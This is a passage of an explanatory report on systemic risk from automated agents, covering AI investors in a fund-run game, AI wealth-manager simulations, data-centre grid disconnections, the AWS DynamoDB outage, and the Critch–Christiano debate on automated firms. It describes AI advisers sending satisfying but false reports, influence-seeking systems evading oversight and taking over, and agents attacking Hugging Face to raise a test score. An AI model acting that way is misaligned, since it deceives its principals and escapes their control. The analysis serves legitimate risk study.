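| Other active investors who redeem | Payoff from redeeming | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.79 |

Each investor should stay if they expect the others to stay and redeem if they expect the others to redeem, so both outcomes are equilibria. All 30 investors receive 1.20 each if everyone stays, but only 1 each if everyone redeems. Redeeming can therefore be sensible for each investor even though it leaves all of them worse off.

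Whatever the other investors do, an investor earns more by redeeming if the fund's strength is below 0.5 and by staying if it is above about 0.77. Well-informed investors can run on a sound fund only between these values, because there each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

The 20 passive investors do even worse. If all 30 active investors redeem when the strength is 0.6, each passive investor gets 0.75 instead of 1.20, and all 50 investors together get 45 instead of 60.

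Whether anyone gains the missing 15 depends on what happens to the assets. The fund sells assets worth 37.5 to raise 30. If the buyer keeps them and they perform as well as they would have in the fund, they will pay 45, so the buyer gains the 15 that the investors lose. The run is then a transfer from the investors to the buyer, as the Flash Crash was largely a transfer between traders. Nobody gains if the sale destroys the value, for example because the fund has to abandon a half-built factory and sell the steel for scrap. A run can also leave nobody better off when no outsider has the cash to buy and businesses close for lack of funding.

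Investors would have no reason to run if the fund paid redeemers 0.8, the amount it can raise by selling assets worth 1. Redemptions would then cost the remaining investors nothing, and they would receive 1.20 however many others left. Some real funds adjust their prices in this way when many investors redeem. This practice is called swing pricing, and Anand and colleagues did not test it.

### How AI investors played the game

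The economists compared two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method by which pricing programs had learned to punish price cuts. The other was DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The Q-learning investors played 500,000 rounds in each of 25 training runs. When the fund's payoff was certain, they all redeemed if the strength was below about 0.558 and all stayed invested if it was higher. An investor would make the same choice if it expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin. They therefore ran unnecessarily when the strength was between 0.5 and 0.558, but avoided a run in most of the range where one was possible.

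The Q-learning investors behaved much worse once the fund could default. In this version, the fund's strength, s, is the probability that it earns a return of 2, and otherwise investors who stay get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should make the same choices. But the Q-learning investors kept redeeming until s reached about 0.85.

The reason is how they learned. After taking an action, an investor revised its estimate of that action's payoff to nine tenths of the old estimate plus one tenth of the new payoff. Suppose s is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. A default pays nothing, so it cuts the estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row would cut it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The investor would then start to redeem, and it would rarely correct its low estimate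 of staying because late in training it had almost stopped experimenting. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but such streaks are bound to occur over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Unlike the "artificial stupidity" of the trading programs described earlier, whose false lessons made their owners richer, this mistake costs the owners money. When s is 0.8 and all the active investors redeem, all 50 investors receive an average of 1 instead of 1.6.

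Anand and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" equilibrium in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), their summary of the work for a wider audience. That description fits when the strength is between 0.5 and 0.77. At 0.8, the investors aren't trapped by one another's choices, because each would do better on average by staying even if the other 29 active investors left. Each has learned to leave anyway, and its owner could gain by overruling it.

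Further tests supported the explanation. When the average return was kept the same but investors who stayed got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, they stopped redeeming at a point about 0.2 lower. Giving less weight to each new result delayed the run but didn't remove its cause. When every investor was active and the fund could run out of cash, redeeming became risky too, yet the investors still redeemed up to a strength of about 0.95.

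The language models hardly reacted to the risk of default. They compared average payoffs and calculated almost exactly how many redemptions would make staying a mistake. They all redeemed when the fund was weak and all stayed when it was strong. In between, they split. Some predicted that the other models would choose the outcome best for everyone, while the rest planned for the worst case or treated both choices as equally likely.

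This happened even though every investor was the same model, with the same prompt and a setting meant to minimise randomness. Tiny numerical differences between executions were enough to change the model's reasoning. Copies of one model can therefore disagree on a question with no single right answer, which makes a full run less likely but the number of redemptions harder to predict.

The information each investor received also affected its decisions. When each language model got its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength, all of them adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming if the reading fell below roughly 0.57. Removing the financial language from the prompt reduced redemptions. The economists suggest this may be because references to money make the model more cautious.

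The experiment tests only one language model and one very simple learning method, and never tests them together. Real funds might also retrain a program that kept making losses. But the experiment does show that agents with the same goal can produce a run or avoid one depending on how they learn, so an owner or regulator can't judge the danger from the goal alone.

### AI wealth managers that sell together

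*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a whole share market in which AI agents manage money for many clients, whereas the investors in the ECB game hold only one fund. The agents form views about 20 large American companies, adjust each client's portfolio and apply automatic rules to limit risk. Some agents sell shares when prices become more volatile, and some halve a client's shareholdings after that client has lost 15%.

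Kohli, an independent researcher, began by asking how many independent opinions such a market contains. If there are very many clients, the average correlation between two agents' views is

(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Here h is the part of an agent's view that comes from its client's own circumstances, and c is the part of the models' views that all providers share. H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Kohli set h at 0.4, c at 0.48 and H at 0.66, basing H on a September 2026 estimate that one company had 80.5% of chatbot use. These values give a correlation of about 0.49. The effective number of independent investors is 1 divided by the correlation, or about 2, whether the agents serve a thousand clients or ten million.

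More providers would help only a little. If every client used a different provider, H would be practically zero, but the correlation would still be 0.29 because the models' outputs are similar. Under these assumptions, the correlation can't fall below that level, which is equivalent to about 3.5 independent investors. This is the danger of a monoculture, in which many agents rely on the same models, data or rules and so tend to make the same errors.

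Similar opinions alone do not cause a general sell-off, because an agent that dislikes one company usually sells its shares and buys another's. In the simulation, a more concentrated market for AI models led to crowding in particular shares but did not make the worst falls in the overall market any larger. The automatic rules made those falls larger by causing agents to sell shares of every kind at once.

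Kohli describes this selling with a loop gain:

k = share of the market that agents manage × part of that money under a selling rule × amount sold per 1% fall × effect of selling on prices

Suppose agents manage 10% of the market and half of that money follows the rule. For each 1% fall in prices, the agents sell shares worth 1.2% of the money the rule covers, or 0.06% of the market. If selling that much lowers prices by 0.3%, the loop gain is 0.3, and an initial fall of 1% grows to about 1.4%. The gain would reach 1 if agents managed a third of the market.

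The full simulation never reached such a point at the levels of adoption Kohli considered plausible. In the simulation, the effect of selling on prices grows with the square root of the amount sold, so four times as much selling moves prices only twice as far. Cascades therefore weaken as they grow. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading lowered prices by about 1.4% or more when they managed 5% of the market, and by about 2.2% or more when they managed 15%.

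Kohli then tested several ways to reduce these falls, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Measure | Change in the worst agent-driven falls |
|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size | No clear change |
| Random noise added to agents' views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different selling rules for different agents | 52% smaller |
| A limit on agents' total trading at busy times | 27% to 59% smaller |
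| Spread trades, different rules and a trading limit together | 63% smaller |

The combined measures caused clients no measurable loss. Slower trading even cut their costs, because an agent that sells gradually has less effect on the price it receives. Each agent in this market sells quickly to limit its client's loss, but the agents' combined selling makes the losses larger, which mostly offsets the benefit of selling quickly.

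The best measure depended on the rule that caused the selling. Making the agents differ worked well against rules based on volatility, since the agents no longer responded to the same signal at the same moment. Spreading out trades worked better against rules that sell after a loss, because it prevented one large sale from triggering the next.

In Kohli's simulations, having more providers reduced the damage when a single model failed. A false, pessimistic signal reached one provider's clients for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equally sized providers. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Kohli's results support this recommendation for shared errors of this kind, but not for sell-offs caused by automatic rules, because those rules can be identical even when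 the models differ.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI wealth managers added. When they made up 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of nearly 40%, by about 8.6 percentage points. The combined measures reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points, although the margin of error extends from zero to about 5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents made the final low slightly less severe, because they had sold early and started buying again before prices hit bottom.

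These figures depend on several untested assumptions. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and only imitate the correlations found among language models. The simulation includes no hedge funds or pension managers, who might soften a fall by buying cheap shares or deepen it by selling ahead of the agents. In a real market, investors who bought at the low prices would also profit. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the size of any one fall, since the combined measures still reduced the falls by 59% to 70% when Kohli varied 14 of the assumptions.

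### How far AI agents have entered financial markets

Anand and colleagues report that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. These programs mostly belong to professional firms. Agents that manage a person's money with little supervision are much rarer. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Kohli describes AI wealth management as still small and notes that large-scale data on its trades do not yet exist.

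Firms have also been slow to let AI decide alone. When the Bank of England and the UK's financial regulator surveyed financial firms in 2024, 75% were using AI, but only 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. That share may well have grown since, because AI agents have become far more capable.

In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress, and that widely used models could share the same weakness. It also said that trading agents might learn to profit from crises and act to cause them. The committee decided to monitor the risks and did not call for new rules straight away.

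In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues expect AI to bring substantial benefits, including better risk management. Their note is based on a longer report that the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, received from its scientific advisers in December 2025. The advisers concluded that the uniformity and speed of AI models could amplify familiar weaknesses such as common exposures, and they recommended adjusting financial regulation in response. Their views are not the board's official position.

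Neither body claimed that AI agents had already caused a crash. Their warnings are based mainly on economic reasoning and on earlier episodes such as the Flash Crash, in which the programs followed simple rules and did not learn.

### Stopping trade and separating agents

The most common safeguard is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. Regulators introduced separate limits for individual shares after the Flash Crash, because it had not triggered the market-wide halts.

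A halt reduces the loop gain to zero while it lasts. Any benefit after that depends on what changes during the halt. In 2010, a five-second halt was long enough for buyers to return to a market in which most companies were worth about as much as an hour earlier. Cutting the price of the fly book had no lasting effect because the two programs kept following the same rules. A pause might not help the Q-learning investors either, because their estimate of the value of staying would be just as low afterward.

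Circuit breakers can also cause the selling they are meant to prevent, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, but because the two thresholds were so close, investors had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed after the pause.

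The thresholds are also too high for many of the losses that concern Kohli, since an extra fall of 1% or 2% caused by AI agents would rarely trigger a halt at 7%. His limit on agents' total trading acts earlier, but the strictest version was in force on 54% of days, which would interfere with much ordinary trading. When he combined a looser limit with slower trades and varied rules, the limit was needed on only 0.7% of days. It seems better to lower the loop gain in advance and keep the halt for emergencies.

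Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and intervention cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible event, but this follows from their assumption that nobody can intercept the action that causes it. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that nobody can recall or a secret that becomes public. It fits most price falls less well, because prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades.

Another approach is to limit how much of the human economy agents can reach. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They describe markets in which agents trade with one another as "sandbox" economies and ask how permeable the boundary with the human economy should be. A less permeable boundary would restrict the flow of money and goods across it, but would also reduce the damage that a crash among agents could do outside. They expect a large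 and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people design it differently.

Suppose AI agents paid one another for computing time in credits, and their owners could exchange at most £1 million of credits a day for pounds. A runaway feedback loop could make the price of computing time soar or collapse in the agents' market, but no more than £1 million a day could leave that market. The limit would also restrict the benefits, since people gain from the agents' work only when something of value leaves the market. If nothing could leave, even a stable market would use electricity and chips without benefiting people.

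A limit on withdrawals can also bring back the problem in the ECB game. If the limit were £1 million a day and the owners of £10 million of credits began to doubt their value, the first to apply could take out £1 million that day and the rest would have to wait. Each owner would then have a reason to leave before the others, even if the credits were sound. If the operator shared each day's £1 million among everyone who applied, owners would gain nothing by applying earlier in the day, but they would still gain by applying on the first day. The operator could remove that advantage only by setting the exchange rate so that owners paid the cost of their own withdrawals, as redeemers do under swing pricing.

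## Automatic controls in power grids and cloud services

A data centre that switches to its own generators during a disturbance can protect itself but weaken the power grid for everyone else, just as an investor who redeems early weakens a fund for the other investors. The controls that make the switch are mostly simple rules with fixed settings, but they act faster than any operator can, and their designers often considered only one building.

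### Data centres that left the grid together

At about 7pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in Virginia. Within 82 seconds, the grid had lost about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that all the lost demand came from data centres, whose own equipment had disconnected it.

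The loss came from a conflict between two automatic systems. When a short circuit occurs, equipment at each end of a line disconnects it within a fraction of a second. Many short circuits clear by themselves, so the equipment then reconnects the line to check whether the fault is gone. This fault was permanent, and every reconnection caused another short circuit. Nearby voltage dipped six times, to between 25% and 40% of normal, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time.

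Data centres have batteries that typically take over when the voltage dips and return the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. Many of these data centres also had a counter that moved the site to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

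Both systems worked by their owners' standards. The line equipment cleared every fault properly, and the data centres kept running. But no more than four voltage dips occurred within any one minute, so counters set to trip at five would not have tripped.

When demand suddenly drops, generators briefly produce more power than is used, so they speed up and the frequency of the supply rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage also rises, because less power flows through the lines. In this event, the frequency reached 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage rose to 7% above its standard level. Operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. NERC considered neither rise dangerous, but it warned that grid planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of so much demand. Reconnecting the load also needs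 care, because frequency and voltage would fall if a thousand megawatts came back at once.

### A larger loss in 2026

The same area lost about 1,500 MW again in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 it lost about 3,800 MW, the most ever experienced by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states. A fault on a 230-kilovolt line again triggered the loss. Preliminary findings in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) suggest that improperly tightened bolts caused a joint to overheat until a conductor pulled free.

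This time, some data centres' disconnection also caused others to disconnect. The first wave took 2,970 MW of demand off the grid, which raised the voltage so much that another 1,099 MW disconnected about a minute later. The ratio of the second loss to the first, or loop gain, was roughly 0.37. Demand in the area served by Dominion, the local utility, fell by 22%, and the grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Operators brought the balance of supply and demand back within permitted limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

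NERC (2026) has also reviewed cryptocurrency mines that, like data centres, cut their demand during faults that the grid had cleared normally.

None of these events left everyone worse off. The data centres protected their customers' work, and other electricity users suffered no blackout. A shared loss would require a wave large enough to bring down the regional grid. The data centres would then have to run on diesel for as long as it lasted, and many of their customers would have no power and so couldn't use them.

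### New peaks at the cheap hour

Controls that save money can also act at the same time. Many electricity suppliers charge less at night, and owners set car chargers, home batteries and heat pumps to start when the cheap rate begins. This moves demand away from the early evening, but it can create a higher peak later.

Suppose 20 homes share a transformer that can carry 100 kilowatts (kW). Each home uses 2 kW in the early evening and 0.5 kW after midnight. Each also has an electric car that needs two hours of charging at 7 kW.

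| When the cars charge | Cars charging at once | Highest total demand |
|---|---|---|
| As drivers get home, evenly between 4pm and midnight | 5 | 75 kW |
| All from midnight, when the cheap rate begins | 20 | 150 kW |
| In three groups, at midnight, 2am and 4am | 7 at most | 59 kW |

The cheap rate leads cars to charge together at midnight, which doubles the peak and overloads the transformer. Charging in three groups would avoid this, and every driver would still pay the low price if the rate lasts until 6am. If the 20 households have to pay for a larger transformer through their bills, charging together at midnight leaves them all worse off than charging in groups. Charging at midnight could still be better than charging in the early evening, when electricity costs more to produce.

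No driver has a reason to be the first to charge later, because charging at 2am costs the same as charging at midnight and one car's delay wouldn't save the transformer. A price that changed with demand might not help either if every charger responded the same way, since all 20 could move to 2am together.

In a field experiment published in 2024, the economist Megan Bailey and four colleagues tested a cheaper night rate with electric-car owners in Calgary. The rate moved charging out of the busy hours, but it also created new and larger peaks of simultaneous charging, which they called shadow peaks. Because of these peaks, local networks would have to be upgraded sooner. The drivers had done what the price encouraged, so the fault lay in the price. In another group, a central system scheduled the cars' charging. This reduced the transformer capacity needed, and the owners tolerated it well.

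Since 2022, Britain has required new home chargers to wait a random time, normally up to 10 minutes, before responding to a signal. The delay prevents thousands of chargers from switching on in the same second, which protects the frequency of the national grid. It would do little for the transformer in the example, because all 20 cars would be charging by ten minutes past midnight and would keep charging together for almost two hours. To protect local equipment, the delays have to be about as long as the charging itself.

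### An empty address record at Amazon

On the night of 19 October 2025, a database service called DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Programs find the database through the domain name system, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of one automatic process emptied the entry:

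1. A program called the Planner regularly wrote plans that listed which machines should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. They worked independently so that the failure of one would not stop the updates.
2. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
3. The Planner kept writing newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and began to delete plans that were much older.
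4. The delayed Enactor finally applied its old plan over the new one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
5. The second Enactor deleted this old plan, and with it every address for the database in the region.

The deletion also blocked further updates, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the addresses by 2:25am Pacific time, less than three hours after the failure began. But the disruption lasted until 2:20pm because other automatic systems were slow to recover.

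One of these systems manages AWS's physical servers and must renew a lease with each of them every few minutes. So many leases had expired that new ones timed out before the system could finish setting them up, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers broke the loop by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines. Later, another system tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. It sometimes marked healthy equipment as faulty and removed it from service, until engineers switched off its automatic response.

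Each Enactor had followed its instructions, and each instruction was sensible by itself. AWS still calls the combination a latent defect, because the design should have prevented it. AWS had added three independent copies of the Enactor for reliability, but they contributed to the failure by making it possible for one to overtake another.

Neither Enactor was an AI system; they didn't learn, and their targets didn't conflict. The outage is good evidence that automatic processes can fail in combination even when each passes its own checks, but it doesn't show how often AI agents would fail this way. An AI agent in the second Enactor's place might have noticed that it was about to delete the plan in use. But it would also have had many more possible actions, which would make its interactions with other agents harder to test in advance.

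The outage came closer to a shared loss than the events in Virginia did. AWS, its customers and the people who relied on those customers all lost service, though a few rivals may have won some business afterwards.

### Dependence on a few providers

Because so many companies build on AWS, the failure affected people who had never dealt with AWS themselves. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of the same database, in September 2015, that also disrupted other services in the region.

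An independent backup can greatly reduce downtime. Suppose a shop's payment system is down for 10 hours a year, at random times, and so is its backup. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for an average of about 41 seconds a year. If both run in the same cloud region and fail only when it does, they will be down together for the full 10 hours.

During the 2025 outage, customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still reach those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Other backups had hidden links to the failed region. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account details returned invalid answers, which locked out legitimate users. Some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, lost access in every region because the software relied on a service in Virginia to look up user groups.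 A company therefore can't tell whether its backup is independent just by checking where it is, and has to switch off the main system to see what stops working.

AI gives firms another supplier in common. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains in which large cloud companies provide ready-made AI that other firms adapt and build into their products. Nobody in such a chain fully understands how the system works. A bank could buy AI agents from two vendors so that one can check the other, without knowing that both rely on the same model. An outage of that model would stop both agents, and a flaw in it could lead both to make the same mistake.

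### Faults that owners fix and incentives that persist

These failures were engineering faults, and the companies that owned the equipment had both the power and a strong reason to fix them. After learning how its failure happened, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the defect. It also planned to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove at once. Dominion inspected the other bolts on its failed line.

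The data centres' disconnections are a harder case. NERC published its explanation in January 2025, but 18 months later the area lost more than twice as much load. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at AWS, gives one reason in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a personal commentary in POWER Magazine. Switching to batteries costs a data centre nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. The grid bears most of the cost of the disconnection, and explaining this externality to data-centre operators doesn't remove it.

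Some of the delay may have an innocent explanation, since Savalia notes that certain changes take years and some existing equipment can't stay connected through a deep dip. The clash between the counters and the reconnecting line also looks more like a fault than the result of an incentive, because neither side gained from it. If utilities published the timing of their reconnections, data centres could set their counters to match.

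Midnight charging is a mild incentive problem because drivers neither gain nor lose by waiting. Dependence on one cloud region is a stronger one because a company pays the whole cost of a second region, while its users receive much of the benefit. Better engineering at AWS would make outages rarer but would not change that incentive.

The number of owners also matters. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that all belong to one organisation from agents that several organisations run in a shared environment. In a shared environment, failures can arise between agents that no single organisation's controls cover. AWS could switch off every Enactor, but a data centre operator in Virginia can't change its neighbours' settings and would gain little by changing only its own.

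An AI agent can also cause harm because of the incentives built into its target, even when there is no conflict between owners. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in pursuit of a test score that served neither company.

### Rules for staying connected

The main remedy for the data centres is a ride-through rule, which requires each site to stay connected during voltage dips up to a given depth and length. The rule makes every site bear a small risk that none would accept alone. Texas introduced such a rule on 1 August 2026.

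The rest of the country is moving more slowly. Six days before the largest Virginia event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, gave NERC until the end of the year to propose its first standards for large computing sites, in *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). According to PJM, these first standards will not set a minimum for ride-through, and it expects that minimum in 2027. In November 2026, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve its own requirements for keeping data centres connected during disturbances. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a separate proposal the same month.

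There is a precedent for fixing this problem in wind and solar equipment, which once disconnected too readily during minor faults. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for that equipment in 2019. Savalia points out that mandatory standards eventually followed, and he expects the same for data centres. The drawback of complying is that a disturbance will reach further into the building before the batteries take over. Operators also have to share their protection settings and test them with the computers running.

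Equipment that must disconnect can be given different settings so that it doesn't all do so at once. German rules once required small solar installations to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, slightly above Europe's normal 50. By about 2011 the country had so many that a small disturbance could have instantly removed as much supply as several large power stations provide. A 2012 regulation led network operators to refit roughly 300,000 installations to switch off at a range of frequencies. Staggered settings could also help in Virginia, though not with the first deep dip, which lasts less than a tenth of a second. The second wave of disconnections in 2026 came a minute later, in response to high voltage. If the sites had disconnected at different voltages, fewer might have left before operators brought the voltage down. Sites could also reconnect in turn, at a pace agreed with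 the grid operator.

Savalia notes that FERC has told six grid operators to justify or reform the way they connect large users, including options for those willing to cut demand on request. Data centres could provide that service with the same batteries and generators that now let them drop gigawatts of demand without warning. A contract could pay a data centre for leaving the grid when the operator asks and charge it for leaving unasked, which would give its owner a reason to remove the counter.

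## Automated firms that trade mainly with one another

A grid operator can influence a data centre through payments and charges because somebody owns it and wants the money. Since 2016, several writers have asked what would happen if software ran most companies, and perhaps owned them, and the companies sold mainly to one another. Production could then keep growing without serving anyone. The scenario is speculative, but it is detailed enough for critics to test its steps.

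### Companies without people

Alexander begins *Ascended Economy?* with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and each change raises profits. Later, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Output still grows, but no person wants anything the company makes.

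Alexander also gives a version with only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and yields 15 tonnes before it wears out. The loop gain is 1.5, so ten rounds would turn 10 tonnes into about 577. If a robot yielded only 8 tonnes, the loop would shrink until it stopped, unless somebody outside kept paying for it. Energy, repairs and land all reduce the gain, so a self-sustaining loop would need many more than two companies.

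Alexander raised the main objections himself. Companies arose to sell to people, or to other companies that did, and nobody has an obvious reason to finance a loop that returns nothing. People also supplied the original investment, so ownership should eventually lead back to human shareholders, however many funds own one another. A closed loop would therefore have to arise by accident, or because a rich person wanted one. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before an economy could form around it.

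### Owners in name only

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests how shareholders could keep their shares but lose their influence. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, because it can try many strategies and keep those that score well. It could therefore increase shareholders' wealth on paper without preserving their actual control over resources, which is harder to measure.

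Suppose a woman asks her AI adviser to spend £50,000 of her profits each year on cleaning up a river. If the adviser is scored on how satisfied she is, it could score as well by sending her convincing reports as by cleaning the river, and the reports would cost less. She would still legally own the shares, but the adviser would no longer be spending her profits as she wanted.

Christiano also worries that training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would perform well as long as good performance brought it more influence, so its developers could easily mistake it for one with the intended goal. An automated company might serve its customers for years, then take their money once nobody could stop it.

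Christiano presents both problems as consequences of failing to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its principal wants. His disagreement with Critch came to center on whether automated companies would still be dangerous if that problem were solved.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes how companies could come to operate without people:

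1. Technology firms sell AI "management assistants" that analyse a company's cash flow, work and staff relations. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate make decisions and close deals faster. Their competitors have to follow or lose business.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. With robotic manufacturers, they form a production web that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
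4. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Auditors can no longer learn much from the payments.
5. The companies sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with their survival, but they depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

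People benefit from cheap goods through most of this story, and standard measures of the economy would look healthy. The low prices also weaken the legal case for intervention, because the main test in American competition law is whether a company's conduct harms consumers. Judged by its results up to the fifth step, the production web might be the most successful set of companies in history.

The early steps also require few new developments, since companies already adopt software to keep up with their rivals. The last step is much harder to explain, because the companies must stop passing benefits on to people, even though people still own them, and must keep operating while their owners run out of water.

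### A process that does not depend on who acts

Critch calls the production web a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue when something disturbs it, and agent-agnostic because different agents can carry out the same steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead along the way, and the group still arrives.

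To make the same point about companies, he retells the story with different actors:

| Version | Where automation starts | How people lose oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' jobs | Payments move to digital currencies that auditors cannot follow |
| Engineering first | Software engineers' jobs | The same |
| Banks adapt | Managers' jobs, and later some banks | Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies |
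| Fast version | Programs that negotiate deals and are paid in a new digital currency | Free houses and favourable news discourage opposition, and factories are spreading across the Earth by the second year |

In every version, competition favours faster production and eliminates whatever slows it down, including human control. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company might not be enough, because another could take its place. He also recommends reducing the competitive pressure and designing ways for companies to cooperate.

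Four stories by one author can show that the result doesn't depend on whose job is automated first, but not that it is likely. Each assumes that giving up human control remains advantageous and that no government or group of owners intervenes in time. Critch also points out that some processes of this kind could protect people, such as a proposed market in which private regulators would compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

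### Would a loyal company harm its owners?

Christiano challenged the scenario in the comments on Critch's essay, asking which of a company's decisions would harm its shareholders if its AI were aligned with them. An aligned company could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any rival, and it would still hand over the proceeds when its shareholders asked. Christiano therefore thought the scenario was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

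Critch replied with the example of an automated chief executive that meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. The systems together harm everyone, even though each one satisfies the people it works for well enough to stay in use.

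Christiano considered it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1. If each decision preserved 99.99% of a company's alignment with its owners, about 90% would remain after 1,000 decisions, about 37% after 10,000, and practically none after a million.

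This arithmetic assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. If the board could restore full alignment after every 1,000 decisions, alignment would never fall below about 90%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much work checking takes. If a few people could do it in a couple of days, a company that stopped checking would save little. If checking became harder as the systems became more capable, owners might be unable to do it even if competition left them time.

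Critch and Christiano also disagreed about why companies devoted to production would win. Critch suggested that they would find it easier to cooperate, because production is a simpler goal to bargain over than human values. Christiano asked for an example of American and Chinese manufacturers cooperating in this way, since a company that gave its discoveries to a foreign rival would normally be worse off. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he gave no example involving American and Chinese manufacturers.

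Carl Shulman, another researcher who took part, argued that AI advisers loyal to governments would warn them of the approaching disaster. A handful of major powers could then force companies to slow down, he argued, since governments have regulated companies for far less serious reasons. Critch was less confident. He estimated a chance of 10% or more that, this century, two or more cultures would lose control of technology by competing with one another, until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. Both estimates were personal judgements.

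### Dividends, human review and safety

Suppose two automated battery makers each start with capital of 100 and earn 20% on it every year. One reinvests all its profits, and the other pays a quarter of them to its owners.

| | Company that reinvests everything | Company that pays out a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Value after 10 years | 619 | 405 |
| Total paid to owners over 10 years | 0 | 102 |
| Share of the two companies' combined value after 10 years | 60% | 40% |
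| Share after 50 years | 89% | 11% |

The company that pays dividends grows more slowly than the other, but it doesn't go out of business. After 50 years it would be more than 1,000 times its original size. Its owners could live well throughout, as long as the larger company did not outbid them for things they needed.

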